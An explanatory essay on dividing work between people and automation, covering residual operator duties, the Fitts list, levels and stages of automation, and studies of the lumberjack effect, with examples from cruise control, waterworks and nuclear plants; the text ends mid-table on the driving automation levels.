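# Dividing tasks between humans and automation, and why the operator's remaining duties are often unclear

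## What it means to divide work between people and machines

*Automation* (2003), by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system's "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human used to carry out. A thermostat fits this definition because it turns the heating on and off with nobody in the room, but a power drill doesn't because it only helps the carpenter.

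Automation seldom removes people from a job entirely. Planes with autopilot still have pilots, and power stations still have operators in the control room. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the work go to people and which to machines. That decision also determines, intentionally or not, what the person will do once the machine is running. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment fit together, have worked on this problem since the Second World War. One of their oldest tools is the list of human and machine strengths that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951.

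### Functions and who performs them

A *function* is a piece of work that a system must get done, whoever or whatever does it. The guidance that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review reactor designs gives examples such as controlling the nuclear reaction and keeping enough water in the cooling system. Designers often describe functions without specifying the equipment or how much of the work people and machines will each do. They decide those details later, once they understand what the function requires. A function can contain smaller ones, so the word can refer to keeping a whole plant safe or to the purpose of a single valve.

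The next step is *function allocation*, which Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, defines as the design decisions about which functions humans perform and which ones machines perform. Some functions go to both at once, as in power steering, where the driver turns the wheel and the machine adds force.

According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review from the NRC, very few situations both require complete automation, for safety for instance, and allow it. Designers therefore end up dividing most tasks between people and machines to some degree. Even a system that needs no operator may need people elsewhere. Some new reactor designs rely on natural circulation to cool the core in an emergency, without a pump or an operator. The review points out that a maintenance worker who leaves a bypass valve closed could still impair the cooling.

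An operator's *residual duties* are everything the operator must still do after automation, including duties that the automation created. Some are tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, as Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*. The created duties are easier to overlook because nobody did them before, so they do not appear on a list of the old job's tasks.

### What cruise control leaves to the driver

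Ordinary cruise control holds a car at the speed the driver sets, so she can take her foot off the accelerator. It does not steer, and unlike adaptive cruise control, it does not react to the car in front. The table compares the driver's duties on a highway with and without it.

| Duty | Driving with the pedal | With cruise control on |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the speed | Driver | Car |
| Steering | Driver | Driver, as before |
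| Choosing the speed | Driver, through small movements of the foot | Driver, who sets a figure and must remember to change it |
| Watching for slower traffic | Driver, who eases off the pedal | Driver, who must brake or cancel |
| Judging whether the road suits cruise control | Does not arise | Driver |
| Knowing whether the system is on | Does not arise | Driver |
| Deciding when to switch it off | Does not arise | Driver |

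One duty has gone. Two have changed, and three are new.

Watching for slower traffic is listed in both columns, but reacting slowly has different consequences. A driver using the pedal begins to slow the moment she lifts her foot. With cruise control on, her foot is already off the pedal and the car keeps going. Mopar, which publishes manuals for Ram trucks, warns that fixed-speed cruise control will not detect vehicles directly ahead, and tells drivers always to be aware of which feature they have selected. In a truck that offers both kinds, a driver who thinks the adaptive system is on may wait for automatic braking that the fixed-speed system does not provide.

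The driver's new duties take more judgement than a convenience feature might suggest. Toyota's *Cruise control*, a section of an owner's manual, restricts the system to highways and expressways, and rules out sharp bends, slippery surfaces, steep descents and towing. Kia's *Cruise Control (CC)* also rules out heavy or varying traffic and any slope over 6%, though few drivers could probably tell a 6% slope from a 5% one by sight. Kia asks drivers to keep the system off when they are not using it, in case they set a speed by accident. It also requires a step that drivers did not have before cruise control existed. After starting the car, they must press the brake pedal at least once before using the system, so that the car can check the switch that cancels it.

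### Doing the work, coordinating it and answering for it

Researchers use *taskwork* to mean the work that the goal itself requires, such as steering or holding a speed, and *teamwork* to mean the extra work of coordinating those who share a job. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, argue that dividing the taskwork creates the need for teamwork, and that each party must be capable of both. Setting the speed, reading the indicator light, pressing "resume" and pressing the brake to test a switch are all teamwork. A driver who works the pedal herself does none of this because she has no partner to coordinate with.

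Dividing work also raises the question of who answers for the result. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, distinguish authority from responsibility. Authority means having to carry out a function, while responsibility means being accountable for its outcome to an organisation, a regulator or a court. This sense of authority is narrower than the everyday one, because a machine can have authority over a function even when a person can overrule it at any moment.

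Cruise control gives the car authority to hold the speed, but the driver remains responsible for it. Toyota states that driving safely is "solely the responsibility of the driver", who must also confirm the set speed. It also warns that the car may exceed that speed on a steep hill. If the driver sets 65 mph and the car reaches 72 on a descent, she is responsible for any speeding ticket, even though she did nothing to change the speed.

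Ijtsma and colleagues call it an *authority-responsibility mismatch* when one party carries out a function and another is responsible for it. The responsible party needs information about how the work is going, has to monitor it, and may have to step in. Toyota's display provides some of this information by showing the set speed in reverse colours when the car is exceeding it, but the driver still has to look at the display.

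Ijtsma and colleagues studied how much extra work a mismatch between authority and responsibility can create by simulating three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They divided authority over tasks such as speed control between the flight crews and the controller in five ways, did the same for responsibility, and ran all 25 combinations. The total demand on each party, counting its own tasks and its monitoring of others, depended more on who held responsibility than on who held authority. A designer who considers only who performs each task would therefore misjudge the workload. However, the simulated crews and controller acted immediately and without error, and the program added a monitoring action wherever it detected a mismatch. The experiment therefore measures how much monitoring a division of work calls for, but does not show whether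 a busy controller would actually do it.

### Takeover

A *takeover* occurs when a person resumes a function that a machine was performing. A driver using cruise control can start one by touching the brake. The car can also force one. Toyota's system cancels itself if the speed drops about 10 mph below the setting, if the driver unfastens her seat belt, or if certain other driving aids apply the brakes. The driver then has to realise that she must hold the speed herself again.

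Engineers often plan for a function to pass between person and machine more than once. Inagaki calls this "trading of control" and uses airliners as the example. Pilots usually control both the plane's course and vertical path during takeoff, often give both to the automation in cruise, and may take either back for the descent or landing. For trading to work, the designer has to settle when control passes, to whom, and who makes that decision.

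Taking over from automation can be hard even when nothing has broken. Inagaki describes a crew who have already entered everything the computer needs for an automatic landing when the controller sends them to a different runway because of strong winds. That runway has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach to it crosses mountains. The crew are short of time and must disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand.

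### Supervisory control

In each of these cases, a person who used to do the moment-to-moment work now sets goals and watches while a computer does it. This arrangement is called *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Strictly speaking, the computer must also "close the loop", which means measuring the result of its own actions and correcting them without waiting for the person. Cruise control does this when it measures a drop in speed on a hill and opens the throttle.

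Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a five-step cycle, which fits the driver well enough:

1. *Planning*: she decides that the road suits cruise control and that 65 mph is a sensible speed.
2. *Instructing*: she sets that speed with the switch.
3. *Monitoring*: she watches the road and the speedometer, and nudges the setting up or down.
4. *Intervening*: she brakes for a slow lorry.
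5. *Learning*: she finds that the car runs away on one particular hill, and next time switches the system off before she gets there.

The steps repeat at different rates. The supervisor makes small adjustments all the time while monitoring. She intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and what she learns may not change her plans until much later.

The staff analogy also shows what a supervisor needs. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that she cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and might not be able to weigh it all even if she were. Ideally, the system would give her only the information she needs for a decision, in a form she can understand, and alert her to conditions such as failures. These requirements follow from the job left to the human, so a designer can hardly meet them without first working out what the supervisor has to decide.

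Sheridan and Hennessy listed aircraft, ships, chemical plants and power generation as places where people already worked this way. Sheridan's *Automation*, an undated older essay, described automation in the car as "just making its entry". Automation has since reached office software. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the same five steps to an AI agent that sorts a research leader's correspondence, drafts routine replies and schedules her meetings. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a similar shift among software developers, who increasingly supervise work they have delegated to AI agents.

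### Exact for the machine, vague for the person

Toyota's cruise control instructions define the machine's side largely in numbers. The driver can set a speed from about 20 mph upwards, each press of the switch changes it by 1 mph, and the system cancels if the car falls a stated amount below the set speed. The driver's duties are less precise. She must set the speed "appropriately" for the limit, traffic, road and weather, pay attention to her surroundings, and not "overly rely" on the system. Kia tells drivers to pay "particular attention to the driving conditions" whenever cruise control is on. It is unclear how much reliance is too much, or whether Kia expects more attention than a driver would pay with her foot on the pedal. An engineer could check most of the machine's side on a test track, but it is much harder to say what would count as checking the driver's.

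Most drivers manage anyway, because they learned to drive before they learned to use cruise control, and that experience fills in what the manual leaves out. People in other jobs do not always have such experience. *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), a set of insights from Google, includes one speaker's estimate that AI is doing 3 of the 30 critical tasks of the company's software engineers, and that universities have historically concentrated on teaching those three. One person's estimate is weak evidence about a whole profession, but if it is roughly right, new engineers are least prepared for the tasks that remain theirs.

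Parasuraman and Riley noted in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that most writing about automation focuses on technical issues such as sensors, controls and software. They argued that when designers and managers automate without due regard for the effect on human performance, the operator's roles tend to become "by-products of the automation". Inagaki imagines such an operator asking whether he or the automation is supposed to be responsible for a function. Sheridan had broken the supervisor's work into steps but still found the proper human role in each setting "difficult to understand".

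Operators should know their duties before the system is switched on. Designers usually specify the machine's tasks exactly, down to the speed at which it disengages, but they hardly specify the remaining tasks, even though they know a person will have to do them.

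## Deciding which functions to automate

An operator's remaining duties depend on how the designer decided which functions to automate. Inagaki describes three traditional rules for this decision, which he takes from the engineer William Rouse. A designer can give each function to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better, automate every function that the technology can handle, or choose whichever costs less for each function. Critics of the first rule proposed a fourth, complementarity, in which the designer plans for the person and the machine to support each other.

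### Comparison and the Fitts list

The best-known version of the comparison rule is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that Fitts edited and wrote with nine co-authors. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints its 11 statements, which the table shortens slightly.

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
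|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting fast to control signals and applying large forces smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
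| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates the functions listed as better done by machines and leaves the rest to the operator. Researchers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at".

The rule is appealing because it puts performance first and gives a definite answer. For example, Cummings (2014) notes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, while an autopilot can keep an aircraft on a steady heading and altitude for hours.

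Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than many of the engineers who later used their list. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might also affect the decision. Inagaki reports further objections. Some critics found the list too general and lacking in numbers. Sheridan pointed out that a designer needs data about the particular setting, most of which do not exist. The better performer can also change during a shift, since an operator who outperforms the machine at the start may not do so after ten hours of work.

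### Leftover allocation and cost

Under *leftover allocation*, the designer automates everything possible and gives people whatever remains. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described the result in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Some large computer-centred control systems had been intended to be fully automatic but fell short, and their operators were "responsible mainly for functions that it proved infeasible to automate".

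According to Cummings, most engineers favor automating as much as possible, and many control engineers see the human as a disturbance to design out. She traces this to their training. They learn to reduce variability and make systems predictable, but most learn little about how people interact with complex systems. Leftover allocation is also easier for the designer, who has to know what the machine can do but needs no data about people.

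Under the cost rule, a function may go to a person even when a machine could do it. A small waterworks might pay someone to turn a valve by hand twice a week because a motor and its upkeep would cost more. This stops a designer from spending heavily on trivial automation. Inagaki objects that both rules ignore human characteristics, so the tasks left to people may not make a satisfying job. The waterworks may save money, but someone still has to be on site at the right time to turn the valve.

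### Why comparison can mislead

In 1963 Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, and an engineer can then in principle build a machine that does the work better. A designer who keeps comparing will therefore tend to "design the man out of the system", as Jordan put it in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote.

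Fitts reached much the same conclusion. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it and could presumably program a computer to do it at least as well. If engineers could not build such a machine, he argued, that only showed how little psychologists knew. He had also come to regard his list as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

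Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report, had joined the critics by 1965. De Winter and Dodou cite him and several others for two objections. The first is that comparing humans with machines leaves out much that affects real work, including fatigue, job satisfaction, time pressure and the organisation around the operator. The second is that machines had overtaken people in more ways than the list recorded. The first objection bears directly on the operator's remaining duties, because a designer compares humans with machines one function at a time, but the operator has to perform all the remaining functions together in the same shift.

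*The ironies of human factors* (2025), from the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that human engineering, as Fitts called the field, aimed from the beginning to make people "perform more reliably like the machines", as well as to fit machines to people.

Jordan's own view was that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. Sheridan concluded that designers should keep the facts in the Fitts list but treat people and machines as complementary rather than as competitors. Cummings gives the example of an Airbus A320 that came down in the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines lost power. The captain used his experience and his reading of the situation to decide whether to ditch or try for a nearby airport, while the flight control system trimmed the plane, calculated the ideal glide speed and adjusted the landing pitch, which pilots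 find difficult to maintain. A designer who asked only whether the pilot or the computer was better at landing would miss what each contributed.

### The same six functions under three rules

In an imaginary waterworks, sensors can detect odd colours and smells, and software can diagnose faults, but an experienced operator does both better. No machine is available to decide whether to warn residents about the water.

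| Function | Comparison | Leftover | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring chlorine | Machine | Machine | Machine, which displays the trend as well as the current figure |
| Adjusting the chlorine dose | Machine | Machine | Machine, but the operator doses by hand on some shifts |
| Washing the filters | Machine | Machine | Machine, on a schedule that the operator can change |
| Noticing odd colours and smells | Operator | Machine | Both: sensors run all day and the operator takes samples |
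| Finding the cause of a strange reading | Operator | Machine | Both: software suggests causes with its evidence, and the operator investigates |
| Deciding whether to warn residents | Operator | Operator | Operator, using a software estimate of which streets are at risk |

Comparison gives the operator an inspector's job, which involves walking the site, investigating faults and deciding what to tell the public. Doing one of these tasks helps with the others, because an operator who has traced a fault knows how serious it is.

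Leftover allocation gives the operator one function out of six, and months may pass before it comes up. The operator must then decide whether to alarm a whole town based on a diagnosis the software made alone. Somebody also has to notice if a sensor stops working. Automation created this duty, and the table omits it.

Under complementarity, the operator has something to do on every shift and stays familiar with the plant, but the operator and the machine have to coordinate more. They need a clear way to establish which of them is dosing at any moment, and the designer has to decide what happens when the operator disagrees with the software's diagnosis. A designer could reasonably consider the extra effort worthwhile for diagnosis but not for washing filters.

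### Dekker and Woods on substitution

All three columns of the table depend on the assumption that a function stays the same whoever performs it. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption. They argue against substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a person's part in a job without otherwise changing the job. In their view, automation's real effects are qualitative because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Even a designer who carefully counts who does what will therefore miss the important changes.

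They also deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than removing a human weakness. Cruise control, for example, gives the driver new duties. Similarly, the waterworks operator who stops setting the dose has to learn how the controller behaves, and may lose a sense of how quickly the water responds to more chlorine.

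Dekker and Woods want designers to stop asking "who does what" and to ask how to make people and machines "get along together". This is a sound warning about the duties left to operators, but designers still have to decide, for example, whether a waterworks will have an automatic dosing pump. De Winter and Dodou cite the researcher Gavan Lintern, who replied that people who give up on function allocation can't expect engineers to listen. Some allocation methods also consider how the operator's duties change. In 1993, Brian Hilburn and colleagues published a framework that includes "transformation", meaning that the allocation changes the task itself.

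### Whether designers really use these rules

Robert Fuld made a more practical complaint in 1993. Drawing on his own experience, he criticised formal function allocation as a problematic and frustrating design method, even though major textbooks still promoted it. In *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), Hancock and Scallen were less surprised by the criticism than concerned that nobody answered it. They wrote that if silence meant agreement, the profession seemed to accept that function allocation had failed. In *The fiction of function allocation, revisited* (2000), Fuld called function allocation "a useful theory but not a practical method".

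Cummings's account of engineers makes the word "fiction" plausible. If a team starts out intending to automate as much as it can, a formal comparison of people and machines may only justify a decision it has already made. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, cited by De Winter and Dodou, provides some evidence against this view. It found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. But those practitioners all applied allocation methods, so the review cannot show how many design teams never used one.

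The profession was divided enough on the question to hold a formal debate at its 1997 annual meeting in the United States. The motion was that nobody could ever allocate functions rationally. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for it, and Woods and Hancock spoke against it. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarise the arguments in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*.

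De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains or predicts the allocations designers make, rather than as a tool for making them. They judge it by six criteria for a good theory, including simplicity, plausibility and fit with observation. In their view, it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine does it better. They point out that computers in real systems usually collect data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list would predict.

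They also argue that critics have neglected the rest of the 1951 report. It raised many of the problems that later researchers accused the list of ignoring. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose skill in flying by hand, and they wanted operators to have active tasks to keep them alert.

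The defence is more convincing on the report's reputation than on the list's value as a design tool. A theory can describe how engineers usually allocate functions even if their choices leave operators with poor jobs. The list's fit with real systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers who learned the list as students may have built systems to match it. Still, de Winter and Dodou fairly object that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. A sensible compromise is to draft the allocation by comparing humans with machines, then look at the whole job this leaves the operator and change the draft if that job is a bad one.

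Cummings offers a way to refine the first draft of the allocation. She sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need, from practised skill to rule-following to knowledge and expertise, and considers how uncertain the situation is. Steady flight suits automation because it is a practised skill and aircraft have reliable sensors for it. Planning a route follows rules, but the computer may lack information about an accident or a storm, so she sees more value in people and computers planning together. Decisions that demand expertise, such as ditching in the Hudson, still need a person to lead. These judgements depend on what machines can do at the time, so a designer would have to check each one again before relying on it. In 2014, for example, she listed interpreting a traffic officer's gestures as extremely difficult for a driverless car.

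### The NRC staff review

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether research has produced better methods since 1983, the year of the main technical study behind the NRC's guidance on allocation. NRC staff searched three databases with 64 keywords and had 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. They cut these to 2,088 by reading the titles and to 638 by reading the abstracts. A quick review of the full texts left 164 for detailed study. The final set contained 123 sources, including some found in the reference lists of papers already accepted.

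Of the 123, 39.0% described qualitative methods, which give descriptive criteria for dividing work but no measurements. Another 24.4% were quantitative, 26.8% mixed the two, and 9.8% did not specify a method. Dickerson and colleagues found no meaningful trend from qualitative to quantitative work over time. In one quantitative method, an algorithm divides assembly work between a person and a robot according to the demands of each task. It then tracks the person's speed and errors, and gives the robot more to do if the person falls behind.

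The percentages are only a rough guide to the field because the search was incomplete. To keep the work manageable, the team left out the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits, and it gives "function allocation", the central topic here, as an example of such a keyword. The team relied on the reference lists to find papers this missed. It also excluded research on driving, because a driver's tasks differ too much from a reactor operator's.

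Few of the papers mentioned the Fitts list by name, but its influence was easy to find. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved said that the human should keep authority over decisions and the machine should do the routine work, which is close to the division Fitts drew in 1951. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that such lists will remain adequate, because some machines now match or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. When either could do a task well, knowing which is better does little to settle which should do it. They suggest that allocation may have to depend more on context and shift as conditions change, but conclude that designers can still start from what people and machines each do well and badly.

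The reviewed literature was much less divided on leftover allocation. Many papers argued against automating every task that a machine could do, and most favoured a moderate level of automation. The usual reasons were that operators lose skill and lose track of what the system is doing.

### What an AI model leaves for civil servants

In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for office jobs. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. About 65% of the variation in these estimates was between tasks within the same role, so a manager who decided role by role what to automate would miss most of it.

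They then had a language model reorganise 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. The model chose which role would lose the post and kept any of its tasks that still needed a person. It marked tasks in the team's other roles that AI could automate, regrouped what remained into new roles, and filled any spare hours with work for people. Most of this is leftover allocation, although the regrouping at least treats the remaining tasks as jobs that someone has to do. The number of distinct roles fell from 603 to 496, while the number of posts fell only from 1,256 to 1,176, so many of the people left would hold broader jobs.

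A separate exercise with 10,000 individual roles shows more clearly which duties automation creates. The model removed 12% of the original tasks and wrote a replacement for each. Of these replacements, 66% explicitly involved reviewing, validating or checking AI output. Assurance work, which includes such checking, rose from 8.7% to 14.5% of working time. Where the changes freed up time, the model mostly filled it with routine reporting and monitoring, which was easier to automate, on average, than the tasks the person had kept.

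These figures describe a model's proposals, which no manager or employee has tested. The instructions also required a new task for every one removed, which may have encouraged the model to invent checking work. Job adverts are an imperfect record of what people do, and Ledingham and colleagues suspect that they often omit routine administration. Still, the proposals plausibly show what happens when nobody tells the designer, human or AI, what the remaining job should be like. When the researchers told the model to add only work that AI could not already do well, the share of added tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching and helping court users, rose from about 23% to 44%.

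In the team exercise, the model never chose to cut a senior role. Its most common reasons for cutting a junior or mid-level one were that the role lacked accountability or decision-making authority and overlapped with colleagues' work. Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts may erode the experience people need to oversee AI, a task the model kept adding.

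## Setting how much of each function the machine does

Choosing to automate a function leaves open how much of it the machine will do. A waterworks computer might recommend a chlorine dose and wait for the operator to set it, or it might change the dose and notify her afterwards. Dosing is automated in some sense in both cases, but the operator's job is different.

### The ten-level scale

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in a technical report on remotely operated undersea machines. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as design guidance. Designers adopted it anyway. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) describes the levels as widely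 used in industry and points to European aviation projects that aimed for higher levels.

The table applies the scale to chlorine dosing. The middle column is a shortened version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator has to do about the dose |
|---|---|---|
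| 1 | Offers no help | Work out the dose and set it |
| 2 | Lists every option | Compare the options, choose one and set it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and set it, and notice if the right dose is missing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Judge the suggestion, then set that dose or another |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the operator approves | Judge the suggestion, and approve or refuse it |
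| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes within a set time | Notice the proposal and judge it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Read the message and correct a bad dose already in the water |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if she asks | Remember to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | Respond to what it reports, and find out about the rest some other way |
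| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Nothing, unless the waterworks still expects her to notice a failure |

The right-hand column is an inference, because the scale mentions the operator only as someone who decides, approves, vetoes, asks or receives information. A designer who picks a level still has to work out what the operator needs to know and how long the operator has to act.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If she is away from her desk, the dose stays the same at level 5 but changes at level 6. After a change, the plant's records may not show whether she agreed with the new dose or never saw it.

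Bouzekri and colleagues examined who performs the function and who is responsible for the result at each of the ten levels, and found that neither shifts steadily from human to computer. For example, the operator has more to do at level 8 than at level 7 because she must request information as well as read it. At level 6, they make the computer responsible if the operator does not veto and the operator responsible if she does. That would give a cautious operator a reason never to veto. A computer also cannot answer to a regulator, so its designer or the waterworks would have to be responsible, and the scale does not specify which.

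### Four stages of a function

The ten levels mostly describe who makes a decision and who carries it out. Parasuraman and colleagues also divided functions into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level. In the waterworks, the operator's duties would change as the machine took on each further stage:

1. *Gathering information*: sensors measure chlorine around the network. The operator interprets the readings, chooses a dose and sets the pump.
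2. *Analysing it*: software forecasts the chlorine level at the far end of town. The operator judges whether the forecast is plausible, then chooses and sets the dose.
3. *Choosing an action*: software picks the dose. The operator checks a figure that she did not work out herself, then sets it.
4. *Carrying it out*: the pump changes the dose. The operator has to recognise a wrong dose from its effects.

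The *degree of automation* combines levels and stages. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. It ranks systems without measuring how much they differ, and some systems cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one waterworks might have fully automatic forecasts but leave the choice of dose to the operator, while another might have no forecasts but use a program that suggests a dose.

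Setting a single level of automation for a whole machine can be just as unhelpful. *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, by Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, gives the example of Mars rovers, which a radio signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to reach. Drivers on Earth send a rover its waypoints and destination, and it avoids obstacles by itself. The same rover has little autonomy in its scientific work, because scientists choose the targets and tasks.

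### What more automation did in 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 would mean that the result always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

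| Result | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked and did harm when it stopped. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. But of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

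The drawbacks of automation grew most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of that change, the score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep up with the situation and so cope better when the automation stops. The −0.90 needs caution because, judging by the individual results, it comes from only two of the six experiments, both by the same research group.

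Most papers in the NRC staff review favoured a moderate level of automation. Onnasch and colleagues doubt that any such rule is safe, since they found no level below which extra automation was free of drawbacks. They advise designers to keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if the operators may have to take over. At the waterworks, that would mean automating the forecast before automating the choice of dose.

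An experiment with 12 pilots gives this advice some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), the pilots followed a flight path in a simulator, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and fired the weapon. In another, it left the firing to the pilot. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept the decision to fire, even though this gave them more to do.

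Hancock had also told the pilots that he would ask them, after the fully automatic trial, how many targets the system had correctly destroyed. Keeping count may explain part of the delay. But a person who is accountable for a machine's actions would need to keep track of them in much the same way.

### The nuclear control-room studies

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments with military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Three of these had results for awareness, but only one had results for manual performance after the automation failed, and none of these results showed a loss. The comparison may be slightly too favourable to automation, because Onnasch and colleagues cite the airline pilot study as a case of worse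 performance when automation fails, although their table has no entry for it under that heading.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies from their years of experiments in nuclear control-room simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

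Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Its participants, mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

The second experiment used licensed crews and is the stronger challenge. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found none of the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

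Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation, because the simulated fault was a stuck valve and the computerised procedures kept working. A tool that helps with plant faults might well help more when it does more, but this tells a designer little about what happens when the tool itself gives bad advice. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which plant readings mattered, rather than what those readings were at the time, since an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open.

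The experiment had no measure of routine performance either, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. In their own ratings, the crews did report more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too easily.

Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Not all other research with realistic tasks supports it. Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation lowered both workload and awareness. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts in a complex simulation with three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results.

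The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But it shows that designers cannot assume the same losses whenever trained crews get more automation. The size of the effect among professionals is still uncertain.

### Whether levels help designers

The engineer David Kaber started a related argument in 2018. He accepted that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, but wanted researchers to describe each level, and how people respond to it, in more detail. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the concept itself was probably at fault and that more detail would not fix it. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) still recommended levels for a first sketch of a system, but added other methods for the detailed design, such as analysing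 how the person's and the machine's work depend on each other.

Some practitioners have found levels hard to use even as a description. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 FAA report on airlines that had given their pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels, several of which later abandoned it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

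The fourth of the nuclear studies, from 1998, had a similar problem. Experts had sorted six simulated scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting against records of what the plant's automatic devices and operators had done. They used formulas that counted actions, added up their duration, or did both. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.

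### The driving levels

Kaber had pointed to SAE International's levels of driving automation as evidence that levels are useful. SAE, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the car does | What the person has to do |
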